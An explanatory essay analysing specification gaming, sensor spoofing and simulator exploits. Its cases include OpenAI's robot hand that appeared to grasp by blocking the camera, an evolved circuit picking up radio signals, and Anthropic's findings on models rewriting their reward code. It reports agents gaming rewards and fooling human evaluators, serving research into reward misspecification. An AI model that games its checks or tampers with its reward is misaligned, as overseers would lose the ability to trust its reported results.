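# What Sensor Spoofing and Simulator Exploits Show About What a Trained Agent Tracks

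## Measurement, outcome and the question a case has to answer

Sensor spoofing occurs when a trained agent makes an instrument record success even though what the designers wanted has not happened. A simulator exploit is the equivalent in simulated physics, where the agent scores well through motions or forces that no physical machine could produce. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 such surprises from across machine learning. The best known is the robot hand in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which moved between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

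People cite cases like this as proof that agents deceive, that agents want reward, or only that somebody set up the scoring badly. These claims need different evidence. To tell which of these claims a case supports, we need to know how training turns a score into behavior and how many steps lie between the world and that score.

### How a score makes a behavior more frequent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent has a policy, a learned rule that turns its inputs (a camera image, say) into actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability. From time to time it receives a number, the reward. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for moving a mug toward the sink and negative reward for breaking it. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a teaching page on one of the simplest training methods, explains what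 happens next: training pushes up the probabilities of actions that lead to a higher total reward and pushes down the others. Simplified to a single action, the update is

θ ← θ + α · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, π(a | s) for the probability of action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) for the direction in which to move θ to make that action more likely. α is the step size. A is the advantage, which is how much more reward followed the action than the policy usually collects from that situation. The action becomes more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The training program calculates A from rewards, and no term in the formula stands for the mug.

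Evolutionary search produces a similar result by a different method. A program keeps a population of candidate designs or policies, gives each one a score called fitness, copies the best scorers with small random changes, drops the rest and repeats. A behavior spreads because the candidates that show it leave more copies.

Both methods can only amplify what an agent happened to try. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, argues that many language models probably finish training without certain exploits that would have been rewarded, because they never happened to try them. So the absence of an exploit is weak evidence that the scoring was sound.

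### From the world to the update

Suppose the owners of a household robot want a warm living room, and train the robot with the thermostat on the wall. Five things then stand in a row:

- the actual outcome: the air in the room is at 20 degrees or more;
- the measurement: the temperature at the sensor inside the thermostat;
- the evaluator's judgment: a circuit compares the reading with 20 and answers yes or no;
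- the reward: one point for every hour with a yes;
- the update: a program that makes whatever the robot did in those hours more likely.

Over a winter, the robot learns to carry logs to the stove. The stove warms the air, the air warms the sensor, the circuit outputs yes, and the robot receives a point, which makes it carry logs more often. The behavior could be tracking the warm air, the warm sensor, the circuit's output or the point. All four rise and fall together every evening, so no amount of watching the robot carry logs can show which one it tracks.

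Then one evening the robot rests its arm against the wall, and the arm, warm from its motor, covers the thermostat. The sensor reads 24 while the air is at 16, and the robot receives a point. If leaning there becomes a habit, the owners have learned that the habit followed the warm sensor when it conflicted with warm air, which they could not have learned from the whole winter before. They still can't tell whether the habit tracks the sensor, the circuit or the point, because those three still agree. An exploit gives evidence only about the link that broke, so separating them would take a different fault, such as a damp circuit that registers yes when the sensor is cold.

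Real cases often have more steps between the outcome and the reward. When OpenAI taught a simulated figure to do a backflip, a person watched pairs of video clips and picked the better one. A reward model, which is a program that learns to predict such judgments, supplied the reward. The person made about 900 choices in under an hour, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of experience. Most of the reward therefore came from predictions of the person's judgment, and those predictions could be wrong even when the person would have judged correctly.

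Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built the ambiguity into test data for language models. One set consists of short Python programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault that initially holds a diamond. Three checks then test the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed description. In the easy programs, the checks always match the truth. In some of the harder ones, the robber removes the diamond but all three checks still pass, because a rock of equal hardness satisfies one and rewritten code fakes the other two. A model trained on the easy programs can learn to track either whether the diamond is there or whether all three checks pass, and do equally well. The two differ only in the programs with faked checks, which make up 10% of the harder training programs. The researchers generated the programs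 from handwritten code templates, so the data show how the ambiguity arises but not how often a trained agent would exploit it.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that even a very clever agent cannot, in general, work out from its rewards alone which of them are false. The paper writes the true reward in state s as R(s), a number between 0 and 1, and the reward the agent observes as C_s(R(s)). The function C_s leaves the true reward unchanged where the measurement works and changes it where the measurement fails. In the paper's example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C_s turns every value into 1 there. Any such world has a reversed counterpart in which the true reward is 1 − R(s) and the corruption is C′_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The agent then observes C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))),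 which equals C_s(R(s)), so the two worlds produce the same history. But a policy that collects a true total of G over t steps in one world collects t − G in the other. If every reward function and every corruption is possible, it follows that no policy can bring its worst-case shortfall below half that of the worst policy. The robot cannot tell from its rewards whether the shower's reward is false or the reward for baking cakes is, in which case it should stand in the shower.

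The theorem leaves out the great deal that people know about sensors and showers, and the positive results in the same paper all assume limits on which states can be corrupt. Still, the theorem means that anyone judging a case needs evidence about the actual outcome from outside the reward, such as a second thermometer, another camera angle or a person who goes into the room.

### Two senses of "tracked"

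To say that an agent tracks the sensor can be a claim about its training or about how its policy works now. Training *selects for* a quantity when it makes behavior more frequent because that behavior scores well on the quantity. A policy *aims at* a quantity when it chooses actions by their expected effect on that quantity.

Training can reinforce behavior that doesn't aim at reward, and an agent can aim at reward in a way that training doesn't reinforce. The essay on behavioral selection describes a circuit in a cleaning agent that amounts to "if the trash detector fires near the center of view, run the grabbing routine". Reward for a tidy room selects for this circuit by strengthening it, although the circuit estimates neither reward nor tidiness. The essay contrasts it with a "seeker" of some quantity, which favors actions that it believes will bring that quantity about. "Believes" is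 meant to describe the agent's inputs and outputs, without claiming that the network contains a part shaped like a belief. An agent could, for example, seek the reward number stored in a log file. If it edits the file while training uses another copy of the number, training does nothing to favor that aim.

Much of the dispute over exploits comes from confusing these senses, which ordinary phrasing makes easy to do. When Dharna and colleagues write that the agent's objective is a policy that maximizes reward, they correctly state the problem that the training algorithm has to solve. But the same words can also be read as a claim about what the finished policy pursues, and that claim needs its own evidence. The 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* criticizes the move from the first claim to the second. It argues that reward shapes habits of computation in a network, and concludes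 that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. The premise describes the update formula above well, but the conclusion is a prediction that does not follow from it. An update that strengthens whatever earned reward would also strengthen a computation that seeks reward, if the network had one.

The word "goal" can also mislead. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) says an agent has an "instrumental goal" to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise the reward it observes. By that definition, the heating robot has a goal of warming the thermostat before it has ever touched the thermostat. The term describes an incentive, so it is a misreading to quote the paper as evidence of what trained agents want.

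The difference matters once circumstances change. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on selection, warns that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different results afterwards, depending on what motivated it. If the owners move the thermostat to the opposite wall, a robot with a leaning habit will keep leaning on the bare patch where the thermostat used to hang, while a robot that aims at a warm sensor will cross the room to the thermostat.

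### Wrong goal, wrong measurement, interference

Lists of exploits tend to put three different faults side by side.

In one kind of case, the designers chose a bad goal and measured it correctly. An agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. The game counted the targets accurately. Similarly, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the block over, which did raise the bottom face.

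In another kind of case, the measurement is wrong. The shower and the robot hand are examples, as is a hypothetical self-driving car from the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues. The car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving.

In the last, the agent interferes with the system that produces the score, for instance by rewriting the program that computes the reward. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares this to an employee who hacks the payroll system to add a zero to their salary.

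All three are formally gaps between observed and true reward, and the 2017 proof treats them as one problem. Judging a case is easier if they are kept separate, because each calls for inspecting something different. The boat had no faulty instrument and needed a different reward, whereas the GPS case had a sound goal and a faulty receiver. Most of the cases below involve wrong measurements. These include physics-engine faults, treating a simulator as an instrument for finding out what a physical machine would do. Interference is discussed for agents that can reach a timer or a test program, and wrong goals appear only for contrast.

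Two terms in the literature divide these cases differently. Krakovna and colleagues define *specification gaming* as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The term covers all three faults, and their examples include the Lego block, the robot hand and a simulated walker that exploited a physics bug. *Reward tampering* is narrower, but definitions differ. Everitt and colleagues (2019) define it as inappropriate influence on the reward process, which includes the information fed to the reward function. Under this definition, an agent that holds a picture in front of the camera is tampering, because it has changed how the camera's image relates to the things that matter for the task. The robot hand probably counts as well. Anthropic uses the term for a model with access to its own code that alters the training process, which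 excludes the robot hand.

Figures reported under the same label may not be comparable. Anthropic's experiment found reward tampering in 45 of 32,768 trials after training that deliberately rewarded dishonest behavior, and in none of 100,000 trials of a model without that training. The tampering consisted of models rewriting their reward code, so these figures don't measure how often models use camera tricks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a 2026 review, compares the paper behind this experiment with a 2025 study of specification gaming in reasoning models and describes the two as measuring related but distinct phenomena. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes models that learn to exploit flawed rewards during training from models that exploit a flawed task after deployment. Below, specification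 gaming keeps its broad sense, reward tampering means interference with the evaluator or the reward, and a spoofed sensor counts as a wrong measurement.

### The order of judgment

With the heating robot, the owners would first find the link that broke by comparing the air temperature with the sensor reading, the reading with the circuit's output, and the output with the points. Next they would establish the actual outcome, which is easy in a living room but much harder inside a physics engine, where the only facts are the ones the engine computes. They would then measure the gap by counting how many of the hours recorded as warm were warm only at the thermostat. Even a large gap would not show that the points caused the leaning, since a robot that never earned a point might also rest its arm on that wall, so they would have to train one and check. They would also ask what the robot could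 know about the thermostat, because an agent with information about its instrument can do deliberately what an agent without it could do only by chance. It makes sense to move the thermostat and watch where the robot goes only after these steps.

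## Tracing where the measurement failed: a camera and an oscillator

The owners of the heating robot could find the broken link because they had a reading for each link. Published cases rarely include that many. The only first-hand record of the robot hand is an animation and a few sentences in OpenAI's June 2017 post, so we have to infer part of the chain from the training method. An older case, an electronic circuit that evolved into something like a radio, has a fuller record that includes voltages and times.

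### The hand between the camera and the object

OpenAI wanted to train agents on tasks whose reward functions are hard to write. One robot learned to grasp objects the same way the other agent learned the backflip, from a reward model fitted to people's choices between clips. It ended up holding its manipulator (the part that should do the grasping) between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp in the picture.

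A single camera makes this mistake easy because a flat picture doesn't record depth. A point x to the side of the camera's line of view and z in front of the lens appears in the picture at a position proportional to x/z. Suppose the object is 100 cm from the camera and 5 cm to the side, and the hand is 80 cm away and 4 cm to the side. Both ratios are 0.05, so the hand covers the object in the picture even though they are about 20 cm apart. The hand looks a quarter larger than it would at the object's distance, but a person has to know how large it should look to notice.

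Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the details of the method. The clips last between one and two seconds. The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip, which it computes from the agent's observation and action at that moment, and these numbers add up to a total R for the clip. The model's predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

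P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The training program adjusts the model until these probabilities fit people's choices. Suppose people pick a clip of the hovering hand over a clip of the hand waving in empty space nine times out of ten. Leaving aside some refinements, the model fits those choices best when the hovering clip's total is about 2.2 higher, since exp(2.2) is about 9. The policy then trains on that difference, even if the people were wrong.

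To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assume a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random. Random errors tend to cancel as comparisons accumulate, but errors caused by the camera angle don't, because everyone looks at the same flat picture and errs in the same direction. More comparisons would only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer. People could also answer "can't tell", and the program then left that pair out of the data. This helps with clips that look confusing, but someone who mistakes hovering for holding has no reason to choose that answer.

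The standard versions of the robot tasks penalize large motor forces, but the researchers removed this penalty because a person watching can't see those forces. A grip also depends on forces, so a person judging a grasp has to infer it from how things look.

### What the policy received

The scene was almost certainly simulated, since OpenAI describes its tests as covering simulated robotics and Atari games. It is harder to tell whether the hand's policy received the camera's picture, because the paper contains no grasping task. Its robot experiments use eight standard simulated tasks, such as hopping, swimming and balancing a pendulum. The closest to grasping requires an arm to move a green dot near a red one. The researchers also trained agents to do a backflip, run on one leg, and keep level with other cars in a racing game. The shorter version that Christiano and colleagues published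 at NeurIPS has no grasping task either.

The paper's details suggest that the grasping robot's policy probably received a list of numbers, such as positions, and no image. For the Atari games, the policy and the reward model both received 84-by-84-pixel images. For the robot tasks, the reward model was a small network with two layers of 64 units, and the rewards it had to recover were simple functions of distances, positions and velocities. OpenAI's post also includes a hand-written reward for the hopping robot, in which the robot's height is the first number in its observation. This is an inference from the team's other robots, and the grasping task could have been an exception.

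If the inference holds, people saw the clip while the reward model and the policy worked from numbers, so the policy never received the measurement it was spoofing. With a fixed camera, the space between the camera and the object is just a region near the object, and a policy can learn to put the hand there without any information about the camera. The numbers may have included the positions of both the hand and the object, which would have been enough to tell that they weren't touching. But training fitted the reward model to people's choices, so a model that detected the gap and gave hovering a lower score would have fitted the data worse.

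The chain for a spoofed clip then looks like this.

| Link | In the spoofed clip | Success? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual outcome: the hand holds the object | The hand is in front of the object | No | OpenAI's description and animation |
| Measurement: the clip from the camera | The hand and object overlap as in a grasp | Yes | OpenAI's description and animation |
| Evaluator's judgment: a person's choice between two clips | The person takes hovering for grasping, or for progress toward it | Yes | OpenAI's remark that such policies trick evaluators; it published no individual choices |
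| Reward: the reward model's prediction | High when the hand is in that region | Yes | Inferred from the method |
| Update: the change to the policy | Hovering becomes more frequent | Yes | Inferred from the behavior the robot learned |

The measurement failed between the first row and the second. Training made hovering more frequent although no grasp took place, so it can't have been selecting for the actual grasp. It could have been selecting for the overlap in the picture, the person's choice or the reward model's number. These three agreed, so we can't tell from this case which it was.

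It gives even less information about what the policy aimed at. In the paper's method, the person's choice and the predicted reward affect the policy only through training updates, not as inputs. The robot may have aimed at a certain position relative to the object, or it may only have had a habit of moving there. Finding out would require a test on the trained policy.

The third row covers two possibilities because people chose between clips and did not have to say whether the robot was holding anything. A person could prefer a clip because the hand was closer to the object, without believing the robot had grasped it. In that case, the hovering might have been a step toward grasping where the robot got stuck. OpenAI's description suggests that people mistakenly thought the robot was holding the object. The team had seen the training, but it published nothing that would let an outsider check.

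### The white lines

OpenAI's fix was to add thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could easily estimate depth. A line at a known place gives a person something to compare the hand with. OpenAI describes changing the picture that people judged and mentions no change to the learning method. Once people could see the gap, they would stop choosing clips of the hovering hand, the reward model would learn to score it lower, and the updates would no longer favor it.

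If the lines worked this way, their success is evidence of where the fault was. The same project also had a failure that better pictures would not have fixed, further along the chain, between people's judgments and the reward model's predictions. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes an agent playing the video game Pong after people had stopped giving feedback early in training. The agent later reached situations that nobody had judged, the reward model overestimated their reward, and the agent learned to hit the ball back and forth without trying to win the point. People were no longer comparing clips by then, so no one had mistaken the long rallies for good play. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people need to give feedback throughout training, but for the hand, more feedback through the same camera would have repeated the error.

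But the evidence that the lines worked is limited. OpenAI wrote that it "addressed this particular problem", which leaves open whether the robot went on to grasp objects. The post contains a single animation of the hand, which OpenAI describes as showing both the trick and the white lines, so it can't be used to compare the behavior before and after the lines were added. The post includes no figures for how many training runs produced the behavior, how often the hand hovered in them, or how many comparisons it took to eliminate it.

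OpenAI's first-hand account and animation are enough to establish that the behavior occurred. We can't infer from them how common such behavior is, and OpenAI presumably picked the example because it was striking.

### The evolved radio

The second case involves physical hardware and no learned policy. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady frequency. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, and Layzell wanted to do without them. His apparatus connected ten transistors through a board of about 1,500 electronic switches. For each candidate design, a computer set the switches, measured the real circuit's output and gave it a fitness score. It then bred the next generation from the better designs.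 The target was 25 kHz, or 25,000 cycles per second.

Oscillation almost never arises by chance in a network of transistors. In preliminary runs Layzell rewarded only the frequency and strength of oscillation, and found that evolution could not get started. He therefore decided to reward any strong output, even noise. The fitness of a circuit became

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)  if f is above 60 Hz

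fitness = a  otherwise

Here a is the average strength of the output and f is its average frequency, over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart. The lowest and highest frequencies among those samples are f_min and f_max, so f_min/f_max is 1 for a steady signal and smaller for an unsteady one. The last bracket is largest when f equals the target. The constant k converts frequency into volts, with 25 kHz equal to 3 volts.

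Of 20 runs, 10 produced real oscillators, with frequencies within 1 percent of the target and outputs of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time, their output was only about 10 to 50 millivolts and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell's explanation is that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from laboratory computers, and that the signals happened to stay steady for the 2 milliseconds of sampling.

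The formula did little to tell a real oscillator from a circuit that picked up a radio signal. With signal strength in volts, the weakest circuit that counted as a real oscillator would score about 3.1 if it hit the target exactly. A received signal of 30 millivolts would score 3.03, about 2 percent less, if it stayed at the target frequency for those 2 milliseconds. The paper gives no scores for individual radio circuits, so this calculation assumes the best case for them. The breeding program ranked circuits by score and always kept the best, so a radio circuit with that score would rank first in a population without a real oscillator.

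| Link | When the computer scored a radio circuit | Success? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual outcome: the circuit generates a steady 25 kHz signal | A weak output of fluctuating frequency | No | Oscilloscope |
| Measurement: strength and frequency over 2 milliseconds | A signal that looks steady | Yes | Bird and Layzell's explanation |
| Evaluator's judgment: the fitness formula | Credit for steadiness, and for strength even without oscillation | Yes | The published formula |
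| Reward: the fitness score | High | Yes | Reported, without individual scores |
| Update: breeding the next generation | More copies of the design | Yes | Inferred from the breeding method |

Like the hand, this case rules out the actual outcome as the thing selected for, but it doesn't rule out any other link in the chain. Here, though, the formula produces a single number that is both the judgment and the reward, so no episode could separate them. With the hand, a person's choice and the reward model's prediction can differ, as the Pong rallies show.

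The fault also has two parts, one in the measurement and one in the goal. The sampling period was too short to reveal that the frequency wandered, and sampling for longer would have caught this. The goal rewarded strong output of any kind, a fault Layzell knowingly accepted because nothing evolved without that reward.

He had already set the formula's lower limit at 60 Hz so that the 50 Hz hum of the British mains wouldn't count as a circuit's own oscillation. The formula had no similar limit to exclude stray signals from the computers, the other source in the room.

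The oscilloscope establishes that the circuits didn't oscillate stably. It is less certain that they were radios, and Bird and Layzell introduce that explanation with "It seems". They support it by showing that the circuits had what a radio needs. The copper tracks on the board served as an aerial, which fed the circuit through an open switch with an extremely high resistance. The output voltage of many of these circuits rose when a person's hand came near and fell again if the person was in electrical contact with the ground, as expected with such a sensitive input. The paper doesn't report a more direct test, such as shielding the board or switching off the other computers to see whether the signal disappeared. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), a later account by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, repeats the explanation in nearly the same words, so it isn't independent confirmation.

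Even so, the radio case helps us interpret the hand case. Ten transistors and some switches cannot represent the fitness formula or choose actions by their expected effects. They still produced an exploit, because a design that picked up stray signals scored well and was copied. So an exploit alone is not evidence that anything was aiming at the score.

Other circuits from the same laboratory relied on their surroundings without spoofing anything. Some of the real oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope as an electrical connection to ground and failed when the researchers disconnected it. All of these circuits produced the output the designers had asked for while the equipment stayed in place. The oscilloscope case is hard to trace to a broken link because the instrument reads correctly, so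 comparing its reading with the outcome reveals no error. Researchers can find the dependence only by removing the instrument.

Bird and Layzell were writing about how new senses evolve, and they didn't regard the radio as a failure. They present the circuit as only the second device ever to have built its own sensor in something like nature's way. They also argue that this could hardly happen in a simulation, because a simulated circuit can respond only to the influences that a programmer has included. Simulated agents do find exploits, but only in what the programmer wrote.

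### Retellings and imagined cases

Both stories have changed as people repeated them. OpenAI wrote that its system can produce "policies that trick the evaluators", which describes a policy's effect on people. DeepMind (2020) wrote in *Specification gaming* that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator". That can mean the same thing, but it can also mean that fooling people was the content of what the agent learned, which nothing in the original supports. A caption in DeepMind's post also credits the case to the 2017 paper, which does not include a grasping robot.

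Dharna and colleagues cite both the paper and the post. In their version, the robot has a "claw hand" and a person looks at the screen to judge whether it is holding the object, whereas the original evaluators chose between two clips. They add that the agent didn't learn the fine motor skills needed to handle objects. This is a reasonable guess, but OpenAI published no test of those skills.

The radio story also lost its qualifications when it was retold. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) mentions a circuit "tasked to keep time" that became a radio and picked up the "regular" emissions of a nearby PC. Layzell's circuits had to oscillate at 25 kHz, and the signal looked regular only during the 2 milliseconds of sampling. The paper also omits the "It seems" from the original account.

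Another example that often appears beside these two comes from the same paper. A cleaning robot earns reward for not seeing any messes, so it "might simply close its eyes". Amodei and colleagues call this robot fictional and use it to illustrate several kinds of accident. In other versions, it covers messes with something it can't see through, or hides from people who might point out new ones. The shower robot and the car with the faulty GPS are also thought experiments. Google's *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), which announced the paper, describes the problems in it as "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems.

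An imagined case can show that a reward scheme has a flaw, but not that an agent would learn to exploit it in training. That depends on whether the agent ever tries the behavior and how much reward it earns. The cleaning robot might not learn to close its eyes, because they supply both the measurement and the information its policy acts on. Closing them raises the reward for a clean view but leaves the robot blind for everything else it has to do. The hand would not have had this problem if its policy worked from positions, because it could block the evaluators' view completely and still receive everything it needed to stay in place.

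## Deciding what the actual outcome is inside a physics engine

Layzell could check his circuits with an oscilloscope because they existed apart from the computer that scored them. A physics engine calculates how bodies move in short time steps, and a simulated creature consists only of the positions, contacts and forces the engine calculates (the simulator state). If the state puts the creature in mid-air, no separate instrument can show that it is on the ground.

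We can still compare the score with the state, the state with physics, and the behavior with what the designers wanted. Depending on which comparison fails, an exploit in a simulator is one of the following:

- a false reading: the number that enters the score contradicts the simulator's own state;
- an impossible event: the score reflects the state correctly, but no physical body could do what the state shows;
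- a wrong goal: a physical body could do the same thing, but the designers wanted something else.

Most of the known cases come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprises, chosen from 90 submissions by researchers who work with evolutionary search. Some of the events were already more than twenty years old, and the accounts rarely include time steps, scores or numbers of runs. Like OpenAI's account of the robot hand, they show that a behavior occurred but not how common it is.

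### A force that rolled over to zero

In 1997 the software researcher Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to write programs that bring a landing aircraft to a stop. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) describes the task. The aircraft hooks onto a cable that runs to two drums of tape, and the program sets the brake pressure on the drums for each 10 meters of cable. A simulator calculates the motion and the forces. The program collects penalties if the aircraft goes past 335 meters, the force in the cable exceeds 360 kilonewtons, the pilot undergoes more than 2.8 times the force of gravity, or the pull on the hook exceeds what the aircraft's structure can take. A perfect program has a total penalty of zero.

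Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but according to Lehman and colleagues, it produced nearly perfect programs almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the search, so he suspected the simulator. The programs were braking with enormous force. The number for that force sometimes grew too large for the memory that held it and rolled over to zero, as a car's odometer rolls over from 99,999. The simulator then recorded no force on the cable, the hook or the pilot, so the program received no penalty.

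The zero force reading is false, and the simulator's other numbers show this without any comparison to a real runway. The 1999 requirements called for the system to stop aircraft with up to 88.1 million joules of kinetic energy. Stopping an aircraft with that much energy within 335 meters takes an average force of at least 88.1 million ÷ 335, or about 263,000 newtons. A record that shows the aircraft at rest and a force of zero is therefore inconsistent.

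The exact mechanism is less certain than the general story. Lehman and colleagues call it a floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point numbers become "infinity" when they grow too large, while whole numbers roll over. They also don't explain how the simulator could record no force and still bring the aircraft to a stop. Feldt's 1999 paper doesn't mention the incident, but it reports that none of 400 evolved programs exceeded the cable limit, which he took as a hint that the cable might be stronger than necessary. A force that rolled over to zero would also appear to stay within the limit. The programs did break the limits on the pilot and the hook, so the force reading probably worked by then, but any conclusion about the cable still depends on that reading being correct.

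### Motion that no body could make

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that turned perceptions from their limbs into torques at their joints. When he bred them to swim, some twitched small body parts very fast and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. Lehman and colleagues trace this to the Euler method, a simple way of calculating motion that assumes velocity and force stay constant within each time step. This is nearly true of slow motion but badly wrong for fast motion.

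A weight on a frictionless spring shows how that mistake creates energy. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting point, v its velocity and ω the frequency of its swing, in radians per second. The spring accelerates the weight by −ω²x. With a time step of Δt, the Euler method calculates

x_new = x + Δt · v

v_new = v − Δt · ω² · x

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). After one step it becomes

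E_new = ½[(v − Δt ω² x)² + ω²(x + Δt v)²]

When we multiply out the squares, the terms −2Δt ω² x v and +2Δt ω² x v cancel, which leaves

E_new = (1 + ω²Δt²) · E

A real spring would keep the energy E constant. In a graph with ωx on one axis and v on the other, the true motion follows a circle, but the Euler method takes each step along a tangent to the circle. Each step ends slightly outside the circle, so the program adds energy throughout the weight's motion.

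With ω = 10 and Δt = 0.05 seconds, the energy grows by a factor of 1.25 per step and by about 9.3 in ten steps (half a second of simulated time). With ω = 1, the factor is 1.0025 per step and about 1.025 in ten steps, so a slow creature would gain almost nothing from the error.

For small steps, the rate of gain is about ω²Δt per second, so a part that twitches twice as fast gains energy four times as quickly. This probably helped the search, because a mutation that made the twitch slightly faster also made the creature slightly faster, which breeding could build on. Small parts work well because a light part swings faster under the same force. The spring is a simplified model of Sims's creatures, which had muscles in their joints and moved through water that resisted them. Lehman and colleagues don't report his time step.

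Sims's jumping creatures used a different error. If two body parts touched corner to corner in a certain way, a mistake in the code that handles collisions threw the creature into the air.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of cells in a simulator that used shorter time steps for bodies with more cells, because it estimated that they were less stable. Evolution produced bodies with only a few cells, for which the steps were long. In one long step, the lowest cells could pass into the ground before the program checked for a collision. The program then pushed them out with an upward force. A real spring returns only the energy that went into compressing it, but these cells had entered the ground without resistance, so the push added energy. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

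The length of the time step mattered because a longer step let a cell sink deeper into the ground. Suppose a cell moves down at 1 meter per second. It sinks 1 millimeter in a step of a thousandth of a second and 1 centimeter in a step of a hundredth. If the ground's push grows in proportion to depth, as a spring's does, the longer step returns a hundred times as much energy to the cell.

In the video game NERO, players train robots as they play and can place walls for the robots to learn to go around. During development, the robots kept evolving a wiggle that let them climb straight up the walls. The cause was a little-known bug in the game's commercial engine, which Lehman and colleagues don't describe further.

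In a case that involves no motion, William Punch worked with physicists who were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the ball-shaped molecules known as buckyballs. The physicists had a well-tested formula for the forces between the atoms, and Punch's program searched for arrangements with the lowest energy. It put all the atoms at the same point. Real atoms repel each other strongly at very short distances, but the formula evidently gave a low energy for this arrangement, which nobody had thought to exclude. This case is close to a false reading, since the energy was wrong for real carbon. But the model contained no other energy figure to check it against, whereas in Feldt's simulator the zero force was inconsistent with the aircraft having stopped.

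Researchers can expose some impossible events by rerunning the same creature with a shorter time step. In the spring example, the energy after half a second is 9.3 times its starting value with steps of 0.05 seconds, 3.4 times with steps of 0.025 and 1.3 times with steps of 0.005. A gain that disappears as the steps get shorter comes from the calculation. This check would probably catch Sims's swimmers and Cheney's robots, but it would miss any error that doesn't depend on the length of the step.

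### Falling that counted as running

Sims scored his simulated creatures by their average speed along the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. Before he got creatures that walked, he got tall, rigid ones that toppled at the start. If such a creature were a uniform pole 10 meters tall, its center would move 5 meters sideways as it fell, giving it an average speed of half a meter per second without a step. Some creatures also somersaulted, which carried them further.

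The simulator modeled the fall correctly, as a real pole would fall the same way, and the speed was also correct. Sims wanted creatures that move themselves along, but his score also counted the motion they gained by falling from their starting height.

Peter Krcah had a similar problem with jumping. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its center of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters, but sometimes it produced a tall tower that didn't move at all. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so that a tower standing still would earn nothing. Some of the new creatures were very tall and, by this measure, jumped almost ten times as well. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and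 fell head first, and its foot swung up into the air as its body turned over.

He couldn't tell from the scores that anything was wrong, because a foot high above the ground gets the same score whether the creature jumped or tipped over. The same problem arose with a lens system that Gagné and colleagues evolved. It was twice as good as the best known designs, but one of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick. The laws of optics allow such a lens, and no one had specified a maximum thickness.

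A fault in a simulator doesn't always make the result an exploit. In 1996 Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in the air, when evolution began taking five times as long. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could no longer turn toward distant targets. The evolved controllers slowly turned the elbow away from the target and whipped it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot, and repeated this until the arm reached the target. Judging from the description, a real arm with its main motor disabled could make the same motion.

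### Whether the creatures really succeeded

Punch's physicists asked his team why its algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and the team asked why the physics model hadn't caught that case.

The team's answer implies that a search can only be judged by the model it works on. The atoms on one point did have the lowest energy in that model, and the swimmers did cross the simulated water, the only water they had, faster than the others. Krakovna and colleagues describe a setting where this attitude makes sense. Researchers who develop learning algorithms use Atari games to test whether an algorithm can achieve a difficult objective. For that purpose, it doesn't matter if the agent uses a loophole, and finding one is even a good sign.

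A team at the University of Freiburg evolved an agent to play the Atari game Q*bert. The agent completed the first level in an unusual order, after which the game failed to move on to the next level. The platforms started to blink, and the agent collected points as it wandered around. Lehman and colleagues report that the best score went from around 24,000 to nearly a million, although the game's counter can't show more than 99,999 and rolled over many times. Those points are as real as any others in Q*bert, but people usually read such scores as skill at the intended game, and here that reading would be badly wrong.

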